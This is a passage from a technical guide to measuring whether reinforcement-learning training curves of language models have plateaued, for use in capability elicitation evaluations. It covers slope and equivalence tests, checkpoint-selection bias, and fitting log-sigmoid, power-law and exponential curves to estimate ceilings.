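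A seed that raises or lowers a whole curve by a constant amount doesn't change its slope. But a seed can also cause a run to stall, so a claim that the recipe has stopped improving needs slopes from several runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) gives a procedure for experiments with multi-turn agents that accounts for variation across both seeds and tasks. The procedure draws seeds at random with replacement, draws tasks at random within each seed, recalculates the result, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the recalculated results gives the interval, which the paper notes is only approximate with three seeds.

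An evaluator can instead treat each run's slope as one measurement. With three runs, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval is the average slope plus 1.7 times the standard deviation of the slopes. If the average slope is zero, the standard deviation must be below 1.2 points per doubling to rule out a gain of 2 points per doubling.

An adversary can also exploit differences between seeds, because the resulting models actually differ in performance. If seeds have a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of three runs is on average about 2.5 points better than a typical one. The evaluator should include this gain in the budgeted claim if the adversary's budget allows several runs.

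### The best checkpoint is partly the luckiest

Evaluators often report the score of the highest-scoring checkpoint. But if several checkpoints are equally good, chance determines which one scores highest. For ten independent scores with the same true value and normally distributed errors, the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value.

If each checkpoint is tested on 100 fresh tasks with one attempt per task, the standard error of its success rate is 4.9 points, and the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints looks about 7.5 points better than it is. If every checkpoint is tested on the same 100 tasks, this excess is 5.3 points, and eight attempts per task reduce it to 1.9. The excess grows with the number of checkpoints compared, and the highest score among 50 is on average 2.25 standard errors too high.

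The simplest remedy is to evaluate the chosen checkpoint again with new attempts and report only the new score. Another is to choose the checkpoint on one set of tasks and score it on a different set, as Wallace and colleagues did with their security challenges. *ParetoRSI-Gym* reports both the last checkpoint and the one that did best on a proxy measure. For the models trained by one of its two agents, the selected checkpoints scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the last ones on five separate benchmarks. Selecting a checkpoint can therefore help, as long as the reported score comes from a different measurement. *LODESTAR* avoids the problem by always reporting the last checkpoint of a run whose length it fixed in advance.

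A lucky early peak also makes later scores look like a failure to improve, so an evaluator who uses the peak to decide when to stop may end training too early.

### Patience rules

A patience rule is the usual way to decide when to stop a training run automatically:

1. After each evaluation, compare the score with the best so far.
2. If it is better, by some minimum amount if the evaluator has set one, save the checkpoint and reset a counter to zero. Otherwise add one to the counter.
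3. Stop when the counter reaches a set number, called the patience.

The rule was designed to pick a good checkpoint before overfitting sets in, and it does that with little compute. It is poor evidence of a plateau because it compares new scores with the highest earlier score, which is usually inflated by luck. Suppose each evaluation makes one attempt at each of the same 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate has barely changed over ten evaluations. The highest score is then about 5 points above the true rate. If the model gains 3 points with each doubling of compute, it will take almost two more doublings for the true rate to reach that score. A lucky score may beat it sooner, but the rule may well stop the run first.

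A fixed patience also weakens as the run goes on. Three evaluations at 100-step intervals cover 38% of a doubling of the step count after step 1,000, but only 10% after step 4,000. An evaluator using a patience rule should set the patience as a fraction of a doubling and treat the stop as a reason to run a proper test.

### Measuring the slope

A slope test uses all the scores in a stretch of training instead of just the record:

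1. Choose the stretch before looking at the scores, for example the last doubling of compute.
2. Evaluate several checkpoints in that stretch on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts.
3. Fit a straight line to the success rate against x, the base-2 logarithm of compute. The slope of this line is the gain in points per doubling.
4. Calculate the error of the slope, σ / √Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², where σ is the error of a single score and x̄ is the average of the xⱼ.
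5. Report the slope with an interval.

For ten evenly spaced checkpoints over one doubling, the sum in step 4 is about 1.02, so the slope error, in points per doubling, is almost the same as the error of a single score. The table gives results for four designs, assuming a success rate of 40% and a W of 0.12. The upper limit in the last column is the top of a one-sided 95% interval.

| Tasks and attempts at each of ten checkpoints | Error of one score (points) | Excess in the best of ten (points) | Slope error (points per doubling) | Upper limit if the measured slope is zero |
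|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fresh tasks each time, 1 attempt | 4.9 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| Same 100 tasks, 1 attempt | 3.5 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Same 100 tasks, 8 attempts | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Same 1,000 tasks, 16 attempts | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.45 |

With fresh tasks and one attempt, a measured slope of zero is still compatible with a gain of almost 8 points per doubling. With eight attempts at the same tasks, the limit falls to about 2 points. The errors in the last three rows apply only to success on the chosen tasks. If the true gain per doubling varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, extending the claim to similar tasks raises the slope error in the third row from 1.2 to about 1.6.

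Shortening the stretch to five checkpoints over half a doubling, still with eight attempts per task, raises the slope error from 1.2 to 3.1 points per doubling. Lengthening it reduces the error quickly but includes an earlier part of the run, when the model was probably improving faster.

The evaluator can also reduce the slope error without running more episodes by concentrating them at the two ends. The ten checkpoints in the third row use 8,000 episodes. Running 4,000 on the first checkpoint and 4,000 on the last reduces the slope error from 1.2 to 0.8. But the result then depends entirely on two checkpoints, and either could be unusually good or bad because of randomness in training. Using two or three neighbouring checkpoints at each end is probably a sensible compromise.

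The slope error formula covers only the noise included in σ. The evaluator can check σ against the scatter of the scores around the line. If the scatter is clearly larger, something else is moving the scores, such as an unreliable judge or real differences between checkpoints, and the evaluator should use the larger figure. Underestimates seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

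### Why "no significant improvement" does not show a plateau

Training may still be improving even if a later checkpoint is not significantly better than an earlier one, although this result is often used to argue for a plateau. A significance test assumes that nothing has changed, which is the claim that needs evidence, and rejects that assumption only if the data would be unlikely under it. When the data are noisy, even a large improvement can fail to reach significance.

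Suppose a model's true success rate rises by 3 points between two checkpoints, and the evaluator tries the same 100 tasks once at each checkpoint. The standard error of the difference is 4.9 points, so a one-sided test at the 5% level misses the improvement about 85% of the time. Even with eight attempts per task, the test misses it nearly half the time.

Using significance in this way also leads an evaluator with fewer tasks, and so a noisier success rate, to declare a plateau earlier. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) define a plateau along these lines in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, which studies how scores change when an agent may work longer on a task, without further training. Their plateau is the point after which raising the limit on the agent's text no longer brings a statistically significant gain. For one model, tested on 189 search tasks with one attempt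 each, the first three increases in the limit brought significant gains. At the fourth, from 112,000 to 128,000 tokens, the lower end of the interval for the gain was −4.5 points, so they placed the plateau at 112,000.

A negative lower end means that the data are compatible with no gain, but evidence for a plateau would require a small upper end. If the measured change at the last step was zero, the upper end would be a gain of 4.5 points. Li and colleagues also found that scores often fell as agents worked for longer, which is better evidence that the gains had run out than the lack of significance. Their definition is reasonable for finding the last increase that is certain to be worthwhile, but not for showing that a model can't improve further.

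### Testing against the smallest gain that matters

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator starts by assuming that the model is still improving by at least some amount that matters, and calls the curve flat only if the data rule this out:

1. Before looking at the scores, state the smallest gain that would matter, for example 2 points per doubling.
2. Measure the slope and its error as before.
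3. Add 1.645 times the error to the slope, which gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval.
4. If the upper end is below the stated gain, report a plateau to within that amount. If not, report that the run was too short or the measurement too noisy to tell.

The full test also rules out a decline of the same size, but an evaluator checking whether the run stopped too early only needs to rule out the increase.

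In the 100-task example with eight attempts, the slope error is 1.2, so the evaluator can rule out a gain of 2 points per doubling only if the measured slope is zero or below. If the model has stopped improving, this happens about half the time. With fresh tasks and one attempt, the measured slope would have to be −6 or lower, which would happen by chance about one time in nine. The evaluator would then be claiming a plateau from a curve that appears to fall steeply.

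To have an 80% chance of confirming a true plateau, the evaluator needs a slope error of about 0.8. This takes about 18 attempts per task at all ten checkpoints, or the original 8,000 episodes concentrated at the two ends. Planning this before the run is important, because checkpoints that weren't saved can't be measured later.

The smallest gain that matters should follow from the safety claim. In the earlier example of a 30% threshold and a final score of 22%, more training would have to add 8 points to change the conclusion. If the adversary could use eight times the evaluator's RL compute, which is three doublings, the evaluator has to rule out a gain of 8/3, or about 2.7, points per doubling. The evaluator should lower this figure somewhat to allow for the error in the 22%. The calculation also assumes that later doublings add no more than the last one did, which is wrong if scores jump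 suddenly after a plateau, as they are known to do in some cases.

Equivalence tests are standard in medicine, where drug companies use them to show that a generic drug works like the original, but few papers on language models use them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does, adapting a method by Kaplan (2026). That method fixed its bounds in advance and included two other checks that would suit an elicitation run. The first is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. The second is a positive control, a known change that the procedure should detect. For a training curve, the evaluator could score one checkpoint twice as the null test and compare two early checkpoints between which the model clearly improved as the positive control. If the procedure can't detect that early gain, a flat result later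 in the run is weak evidence that the model has stopped improving.

Testing for a plateau after every evaluation and stopping at the first positive result makes an error more likely. If the model is really gaining exactly 2 points per doubling, a single test has a 5% chance of falsely indicating a plateau. Ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one such error. Tests on overlapping stretches of one run are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. To reduce this risk, the evaluator can plan one or two tests at fixed points, or confirm a positive result with new attempts on the same checkpoints.

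### Change-point detection

The slope test needs a stretch of training chosen in advance. Change-point methods instead look for the place where the curve bends:

1. For each possible break, fit one line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it.
2. Keep the break that leaves the smallest squared errors.
3. Compare this fit with a single line through all the scores, and accept the break only if the improvement is larger than noise would produce.

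The ordinary significance threshold for one break is too lenient in step 3, because the method has tried many possible breaks and kept the best. The evaluator can set a better threshold by simulating a few thousand curves with the measured amount of noise but no break, and recording how much the best break improves the fit in each.

Even a real break shows only that the slope changed. A model that slows from 8 points per doubling to 3 has a clear change point but is still improving. The method also assumes a sharp bend, whereas training curves usually flatten gradually, so the location of the break depends largely on how far the data extend.

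Searching for a flat segment also creates a selection effect, similar to the one for the best checkpoint, because the search tends to find a segment where noise hides a slope. A slope test on the same scores is then biased towards finding a plateau. It is safer to use the change point to decide where the plateau might begin, continue the run for another doubling, and apply the equivalence test only to the new checkpoints.

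### Smoothing and correlated checkpoints

Many published curves show a moving average, which makes a graph easier to read but can make a test for flatness less reliable. In the design with one attempt at each of the same 100 tasks, averaging five consecutive scores reduces the error from 3.5 points to about 1.5. But two neighbouring averages share four of their five scores, so they move together. If an evaluator fits a line to the smoothed points as though they were independent, the interval will be too narrow. The line should be fitted to the raw scores instead, because the fit already averages out the noise.

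Smoothing also delays the curve. An average of the last five scores describes the model as it was about two evaluations ago. An exponential average that gives 90% of the weight to the previous average and 10% to the new score lags by about nine evaluations if the model is improving steadily. With ten evaluations per doubling, that curve could not yet show most of the progress made during the latest doubling.

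The raw scores may be correlated too. Fresh attempts at each checkpoint make the attempt noise independent, but the checkpoints all come from one run. If a few unlucky updates make the model worse, the next several checkpoints may also be worse. When neighbouring deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 that fades with distance, ten scores determine an average about as well as three or four independent ones. The formula for the slope error then also underestimates the error, and evaluating more checkpoints in the same stretch helps less than it seems to.

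If scores stay above the trend line for several evaluations and then below it for several more, the deviations of neighbouring checkpoints are probably correlated. The evaluator can allow for this by resampling blocks of neighbouring checkpoints instead of single ones, although ten checkpoints give very few blocks. Further runs with different seeds are more informative because the deviations are independent from one run to another.

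### Learning-rate schedules

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Many recipes reduce it to zero by the planned end of the run. Near the end, the weights hardly move, so the success rate levels off even if the model could have learned much more.

The sum of the learning rates over a stretch of training is a rough measure of how far the weights could move. If the rate falls linearly to zero, the last tenth of the steps contributes only 1% of the total and the last half contributes 25%. With a cosine schedule, those shares are about 0.2% and 18%. At a constant rate, the last half would contribute 50%. A slope test over the last doubling of steps, which is the last half of the run, would therefore measure training that the schedule has deliberately slowed. A model that has flattened by the end of a 1,000-step run might still be improving quickly at step 1,000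 if the evaluator had planned 4,000 steps.

Reducing the learning rate may also raise the score for a while, because smaller updates reduce random fluctuations in the weights. The curve then rises a little and flattens, which looks much like a run reaching its limit.

To avoid these effects, the evaluator can hold the learning rate constant over the stretch of training used for the plateau test, and reduce it only afterwards if that gives a better final model. If the run has already finished, the evaluator can resume from a checkpoint saved before the rate fell and keep the earlier rate. If the success rate then keeps rising, the original curve was flat because of the learning-rate schedule.

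## How is a saturating curve fitted to RL compute?

A slope test covers only the training already measured. To estimate how much more training with the same recipe would raise the score, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the rest of the curve. Researchers usually choose a curve that levels off, fit it to the available held-out scores, and use the fit to estimate either the ceiling or the score at a larger compute budget.

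Much of this work follows Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in their experiments and presented the study at ICLR 2026. Several later papers have adopted their equation.

### The log-sigmoid curve

The equation gives the held-out success rate R after an amount C of RL compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

- R₀ is the success rate before reinforcement learning.
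- A is the ceiling, the rate that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
- Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steep the curve is. With a larger B, the run makes most of its gain within a narrower range of compute.

The share of the total gain that the run has made by compute C is therefore:

share = 1 / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

This curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, hence the name log-sigmoid, and it is steepest at Cmid. With B = 1.92, the doubling of compute centred on Cmid produces about a third of the total gain. Well past Cmid, each doubling divides the remaining gain by about 2^B, which removes nearly three-quarters of it for the same B.

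Khatri and colleagues developed the method on an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on worked solutions to write out its reasoning. They compared individual training choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then trained ScaleRL and variants of it, each with one choice reversed, for 16,000 GPU-hours per run, and extended the largest run to 100,000 GPU-hours. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, so a falling learning rate can't explain why their curves level off.

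### The fitting procedure

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to their held-out scores in four steps:

1. Discard the scores from roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours.
2. List candidate ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, and 100 evenly spaced candidates for Cmid between 100 and 40,000 GPU-hours.
3. For each of the 7,100 pairs, find the B that brings the curve closest to the remaining scores.
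4. Keep the combination with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The cutoff in step 1 corresponds to about one pass through the training problems. During that pass the success rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line, though in less stable recipes it may level off too soon or fluctuate. Khatri and colleagues call the cutoff a heuristic. A later cutoff left too few scores to fit, and an earlier one often included noise. The figure of 1,500 depends on their set of problems, so an evaluator with different tasks can reasonably start with the end of the first pass instead.

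Khatri and colleagues search over a grid because they found it difficult to fit A, B and Cmid all at once. The algebra shows one reason. When C is much smaller than Cmid, the curve is approximately:

R(C) ≈ R₀ + [(A − R₀) / Cmid^B] × C^B

Early scores depend on A and Cmid only through the ratio in square brackets, so a high ceiling with a late midpoint can produce nearly the same early scores as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. For example, one curve might have a total gain of 30 points and a midpoint of 11,272 GPU-hours, and another a gain of 60 points and a midpoint of 16,300, both with B = 1.89. They differ by 0.2 points at 4,000 GPU-hours, 2 points at 8,000 and almost 10 at 16,000. An evaluator who stopped at 4,000 could barely tell which ceiling was right, but a grid search would still return a single best value for A.

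The procedure estimates only the other three parameters, so R₀ must be set separately. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) sets it to the model's score after supervised fine-tuning, just before reinforcement learning begins. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds an offset that lets the fitted curve start above that score, because the starting score doesn't always match the later trend. The offset can improve the fit, but it adds another parameter to estimate from the same scores.

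Once an evaluator has a value for A, a simple plot can check the shape of the curve. Rearranging the equation gives:

ln[(R − R₀) / (A − R)] = B × ln C − B × ln Cmid

If the log-sigmoid curve is right, plotting the left side against ln C gives a straight line with slope B. Khatri and colleagues use a similar rearrangement to compare the efficiency of recipes with about the same ceiling. They average the ceilings, refit every curve with the ceiling fixed at that average, and compare the slopes. The plot is less useful close to the ceiling, where A − R is small and noise in the score shifts the points a lot.

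### A worked example

Khatri and colleagues report the fitted parameters for their larger runs, from which it is easy to work out how far along each run was. To find the compute at which a run has made 95% of its gain, set the share to 0.95. Then (Cmid / C)^B = 1/0.95 − 1 = 1/19, so:

C = Cmid × 19^(1/B)

For the standard ScaleRL run, A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and Cmid = 2,542. At 8,000 GPU-hours, (2,542 / 8,000)^1.92 is about 0.11, so the share is 1/1.11, or 90%. The run reaches 95% at 2,542 × 19^(1/1.92), or about 11,800 GPU-hours.

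The standard run limited each answer to about 14,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the fit gives A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and Cmid = 11,272. At 8,000 GPU-hours, this longer-answer run has made only 34% of its gain, and it needs about 53,500 GPU-hours to reach 95%. A run of 8,000 GPU-hours would therefore come close to its ceiling with the 14,000-token limit but fall far short with the 32,000-token limit, although the model and algorithm are the same.

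The last two columns of the table apply the same formulas to other runs.

| Run | A | B | Cmid (GPU-hours) | Share of gain at 8,000 GPU-hours | GPU-hours for 95% of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 90% | 11,800 |
| 32,000-token limit | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 34% | 53,500 |
| Batch size of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 37% | 61,700 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 74% | 25,300 |
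| Mathematics and code together, code score | 0.615 | 1.09 | 1,675 | 85% | 25,000 |

The code score has the earliest midpoint in the table, but it takes more than twice as much compute as the standard run to reach 95% of its gain because its B is low. Each doubling of compute adds only about half of the remaining gain, so after fast early progress, an evaluator would see a slow rise that noise could easily hide.

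### How well did the fits predict later scores?

The longest run used the batch size of 2,048. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to its scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, continued training to 100,000, and found that the new scores lay close to the extrapolated curve. They repeated the test on the larger model, fitting the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing training to 45,000. They also fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of the 16,000-hour runs, and the later scores again agreed well with the extrapolation.

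These tests are less demanding than they look, because most of the runs had already made most of their gain by the end of the data used for the fit. According to the parameters in the table, the longest run had made 93% of its gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% at 100,000. The total gain can't exceed the ceiling of 64.5 points, so a forecast of no improvement after 50,000 GPU-hours would have missed by at most about 3 points. For the larger model, the share rose from 90% to 98%, a gain of at most 6 points. The results are good evidence that these runs were levelling off where the fits placed the ceiling, but weaker evidence that a fit to the first third of a curve would find the ceiling.

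Khatri and colleagues also checked whether the ceiling depends on which scores go into the fit. For the longest run, they compared the log-sigmoid curve with a power law, the usual choice for pre-training:

| Scores used in the fit (GPU-hours) | A, log-sigmoid | A, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.645 | 0.74 |
| 0 to 50,000 | 0.645 | not reported |
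| 0 to 100,000 | 0.655 | not reported |

The run levelled off near 0.65, but a power law with a ceiling of 1.0 would lead an evaluator to think that more compute could eventually make the model solve every problem. The log-sigmoid ceiling hardly moved, although every window in the comparison extends to at least 50,000 GPU-hours, well past the bend. Changing where the fit starts is also a milder test than changing where it ends, which an evaluator can do on their own data by refitting without the last quarter or half of the scores. If A moves a lot, the scores don't yet determine it.

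Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times to see how much the fitted ceiling, A, varies with the random seed. It varied by at most 0.015, and they suggest a margin of 0.02, or 2 percentage points. This margin applies to runs that had made about 90% of their gain by the end of the fitted range and were tested on 1,000 problems. It would be much larger for an agent evaluation with 100 tasks or for a run that stopped near its midpoint. Khatri and colleagues didn't find a general margin for B, because its uncertainty depends on the value of A.

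An evaluator with only one run can still estimate the effect of measurement noise. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* uses a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new scores from the fitted curve plus noise, refits the curve, repeats this 500 times, and takes the middle 90% of the resulting ceilings as an interval. The paper reports ceilings only for its smallest models, with 20 million parameters, because no other runs had begun to level off. It estimates that determining the ceilings of its larger models would take roughly ten times as much RL compute per run. Evaluators of elicitation runs should likewise report no ceiling if the scores haven't begun to level off.

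### The power law

The power law has the form:

R(C) = A − D / C^B

It is closely related to the log-sigmoid curve. When C is much larger than Cmid, (Cmid / C)^B is small, and 1/(1 + x) is approximately 1 − x for small x. The log-sigmoid curve then becomes:

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) × Cmid^B / C^B

This is a power law with D = (A − R₀) × Cmid^B. For the standard ScaleRL run at 16,000 GPU-hours, the log-sigmoid curve gives 97.2% of the total gain, A − R₀, and the power law gives 97.1%. The curves differ more at lower compute, with 70% and 58% at 4,000 GPU-hours and 50% and 0% at the midpoint, Cmid.

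The difference explains why the power law did so badly on the longest run. On a logarithmic axis, a power law is steepest at the start and then flattens, so it can't follow the lower half of an S. The midpoint of that run was about 10,900 GPU-hours, so a fit starting at 1,500 includes many scores from when the curve was still getting steeper. To match them, the power law has to flatten very slowly, which requires a high ceiling. Starting the fit at 5,000 removes some of these scores and lowers the ceiling from 1.0 to 0.74. Khatri and colleagues found that the power law gave the correct ceiling only when fitted to scores from the high-compute range, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

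For an evaluator who is already past the bend, the power law offers a quick estimate of the remaining gain. If the latest doubling of compute added d points, then:

remaining gain = d / (2^B − 1)

With d = 3, the remaining gain is 1.1 points if B is 1.92, 2.7 points if B is 1.09 and 7.2 points if B is 0.5. The same measured slope can therefore mean that the run is nearly finished or that it still has more than twice d left to gain. A slope test can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure B, which the evaluator can only estimate from how the slope changed over earlier doublings.

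### The exponential curve

Other researchers use an exponential curve, which approaches its ceiling faster:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀) × e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of training steps, R∞ is the ceiling and λ is the rate of approach. The remaining gain shrinks by the same factor over every fixed number of steps, whereas on a log-sigmoid curve each such reduction requires a doubling of compute. Nimmaturi, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models*, found that an exponential approximated the training reward of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they propose using the fitted curve to choose when to stop training.

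*Predictable GRPO* (Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this shape. It assumes that the model's average reward alone is enough to describe its progress, and that training pulls this reward towards a fixed point. Near the fixed point, the pull is proportional to the remaining distance, which produces an exponential curve. But momentum in the optimiser carries earlier updates forward, so the reward behaves as if it had inertia. The algorithm also learns from attempts by a slightly older copy of the model, and this delay weakens the damping that keeps the reward from overshooting. Including both effects gives the equation of a damped spring.

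With a small learning rate, no momentum and frequent updates to the sampling copy, the damping dominates and the equation reduces to the simple exponential. Keeping the inertia gives, in the case where the reward is just short of overshooting:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀) × (1 + ωt) × e^(−ωt)

This curve starts slowly, rises fastest at t = 1/ω, and then levels off. The simple exponential rises fastest at the first step, so it can't represent a slow start.

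Ghosh and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems and fitted the slow-start curve to the results. The curve explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward. It explained 92–98% of the variation in held-out reward with groups of 16 attempts, but only about 55–69% with groups of four. They attribute the weaker fits to sparse evaluation, because held-out reward was measured only every 100 steps. These percentages describe fits to entire runs, and a curve with three adjustable parameters can closely fit a smooth rise without predicting what follows. The derivation also depends on the single-number assumption, which Ghosh and colleagues say holds exactly only in simplified models and approximately in neural networks.

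The choice between an exponential and a log-sigmoid curve has little effect until late in the run. Reaching 90% of the gain takes 3.3 times as much compute as reaching half on an exponential, and 3.1 times as much on a log-sigmoid curve with B = 1.92. But reaching 99% takes twice as much compute as reaching 90% on the exponential, 3.5 times as much on that log-sigmoid curve, and 9 times as much on one with B = 1.09. An evaluator who uses an exponential to plan the length of a run will tend to stop too soon if the true curve has a long tail.

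### Can the data tell the curves apart?

Scores from a single run often can't distinguish one saturating curve from another. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) gives an unusually clear comparison, although it concerns agents that work on a task for many hours without weight updates. It averaged scores over many tasks and fitted five curves to them as a function of working time. The typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid curve, between 0.398 and 0.404 for three other S-shaped curves, and 0.717 for a log-linear curve. The data therefore supported a levelling-off but hardly favoured one S-shape over another.

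One of those alternatives was the Weibull curve, a generalisation of the exponential:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) × (1 − e^(−(C/s)^k))

Here s sets the scale of compute and k the steepness. Choosing this curve over the log-sigmoid can change the estimated ceiling. If three scores lie exactly on the standard ScaleRL curve at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, a Weibull curve through them levels off at 92% of the log-sigmoid curve's total gain. If that gain is 40 points, the two ceilings are about 3 points apart, which is more than the 2-point margin from repeated runs. Fitting many scores would narrow the disagreement only if the noise were small enough for the difference in shape to be detectable.

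For this reason, an evaluator should fit at least two saturating curves and report the range of ceilings. The bootstrap doesn't cover uncertainty about which curve to use, because it simulates every new set of scores from the same assumed curve. The mathematics doesn't settle the choice either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives both the log-sigmoid and the log-linear curve as local approximations to the same simplified model of training, but this derivation doesn't establish how far either curve can predict later scores.

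*EdgeBench* also found that the fit became steadily more precise as the average included more tasks. Progress on single tasks had long flat stretches and sudden improvements, and only the average followed a smooth curve. An elicitation run tested on a few dozen tasks may therefore not follow any simple curve closely, even with many attempts at each task.

### Fitting noisy and unstable runs

The least-squares method gives large errors a lot of weight, so one bad checkpoint can shift the whole curve. Ding and colleagues use a more robust procedure for training runs on mathematics:

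1. Fit the curve and calculate each score's residual, its distance above or below the curve.
2. Calculate the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance of the residuals from their median.
3. Give each score the value 0.6745 × (residual − median residual) / MAD, and remove scores for which this is too large in either direction.
4. Refit using only a set fraction of the remaining scores, those with the smallest squared residuals. Repeat this step until the parameters stop changing.

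The factor 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as a standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. Step 4 is known as least trimmed squares. Ding and colleagues fitted each curve to the earlier part of a run, on average 71% of the scores, and tested it on the rest. The typical error was 0.86 points. They split runs differently depending on how quickly each one converged. Fixing the split in advance would have made the test stricter.

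Removing outliers is safest when the evaluator has an independent reason to distrust them, such as a fault in the test environment. A group of high scores at the end of a run may be the start of a real improvement, and an automatic rule could remove the evidence that the run hasn't converged. The evaluator should report which scores the procedure removed and what the ceiling would be with them included.

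When a run doesn't follow a sigmoid, for example because performance collapses, Ding and colleagues use the highest observed score as the ceiling. This may be adequate for ranking training methods, but in a safety evaluation it combines two errors. Luck tends to inflate the highest of many noisy scores, and a run that collapses doesn't show what a stable run would have achieved. The result could be above or below the recipe's real ceiling, so an evaluator should describe it as the best observed score.

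### What the ceiling does not mean

A is specific to one starting model, one recipe and one set of held-out tasks, so it is not the limit of what a model can do. In the worked example, raising the token limit increased A from 0.610 to 0.645, and several other training choices also change it.

Other kinds of training can also exceed the fitted ceiling. Ding and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 74.3 points, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, for the better of their RL-only methods on Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning on a large set of worked solutions took the same model to 76.9, and RL after that raised the score further. An evaluator who reported 74.3 as the model's limit would have been wrong, even though that figure already allows for unlimited RL compute. An adversary who can collect or generate worked solutions could use supervised fine-tuning in the same way.

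The ceiling also depends on the starting checkpoint. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compared ten models of the same size but with different pre-training, and found ceilings from 0.12 to 0.47. Models that predicted text better after pre-training generally had higher ceilings. A ceiling fitted on one checkpoint therefore can't be reused for another version of the model, even one with the same architecture.

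When a claim states a compute budget, the evaluator should report the curve's value at that budget instead of A. At 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard ScaleRL run has made 97% of its gain, but the run with the 32,000-token limit has made only 66%.

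## How far ahead can a fitted curve be trusted?

An evaluator may need to estimate the score a model would reach with more compute than the run used. For example, a safety claim may have to cover an adversary with ten times the evaluator's budget. Without more training, the evaluator can only get that estimate by extending the fitted curve past the last checkpoint. Even a curve that closely fits every existing score can be badly wrong that far out.

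### Why a good fit can leave the ceiling open

Suppose an evaluator measures compute in units of their budget, so the run ends at 1. The model scored 20% before training, 30% at a quarter of the budget and 40% at the end. Curve one is a log-sigmoid with A = 0.45, B = 1.29 and Cmid = 0.34. Curve two has A = 0.70, B = 0.71 and Cmid = 1.77. The table also includes a curve with a ceiling of 100% (B = 0.611, Cmid = 6.04) and a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling.

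| Success rate (%) at a compute of | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve one (ceiling 45%) | 30.0 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 44.7 |
| Curve two (ceiling 70%) | 30.0 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 46.1 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Ceiling 100% | 30.0 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 55.0 | 66.1 |
| Log-linear | 30.0 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 56.6 |

Curves one and two agree at 0.25 and 1 times the budget and differ by about one point in between. But at ten times the budget, they predict about 45% and 59%.

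With R₀ fixed, a log-sigmoid curve has three parameters, and fitting them requires measuring the curve's height, its slope, and how fast the slope is changing. The height and slope are easy to measure, but they are nearly the same for all four curves over this range. The curves differ in how the slope changes. Curve one slows down, gaining 5.5 points in the doubling from 0.25 to 0.5 and 4.5 in the next, while curve two gains 4.5 and then 5.5. The ceiling depends mostly on this change in slope, which is very sensitive to noise because it is a difference between two differences.

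The trade-off between A and B is visible in the formula for the slope, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* derives by differentiating the log-sigmoid curve. If g is the gain so far and G is the total gain, A − R₀, then:

gain per doubling ≈ 0.69 × B × g × (1 − g/G)

At half the budget, g is about 15 points. The slope there is 5.3 points per doubling with G = 25 and B = 1.29, and 5.1 with G = 50 and B = 0.71. The two slopes are nearly equal because the smaller B almost offsets the effect of the larger total gain.

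Suppose the evaluator scores ten checkpoints between 0.25 and 1, spaced evenly on the logarithmic axis, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks. If W is 0.12, as in the earlier examples, each score has a standard error of 1.2 points. The average slope is about 5 points per doubling, with a standard error of 0.6. But the difference in curvature between curves one and two is only about one standard error, so the evaluator can't tell a ceiling of 45% from one of 70%. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks, the same difference is about four standard errors.

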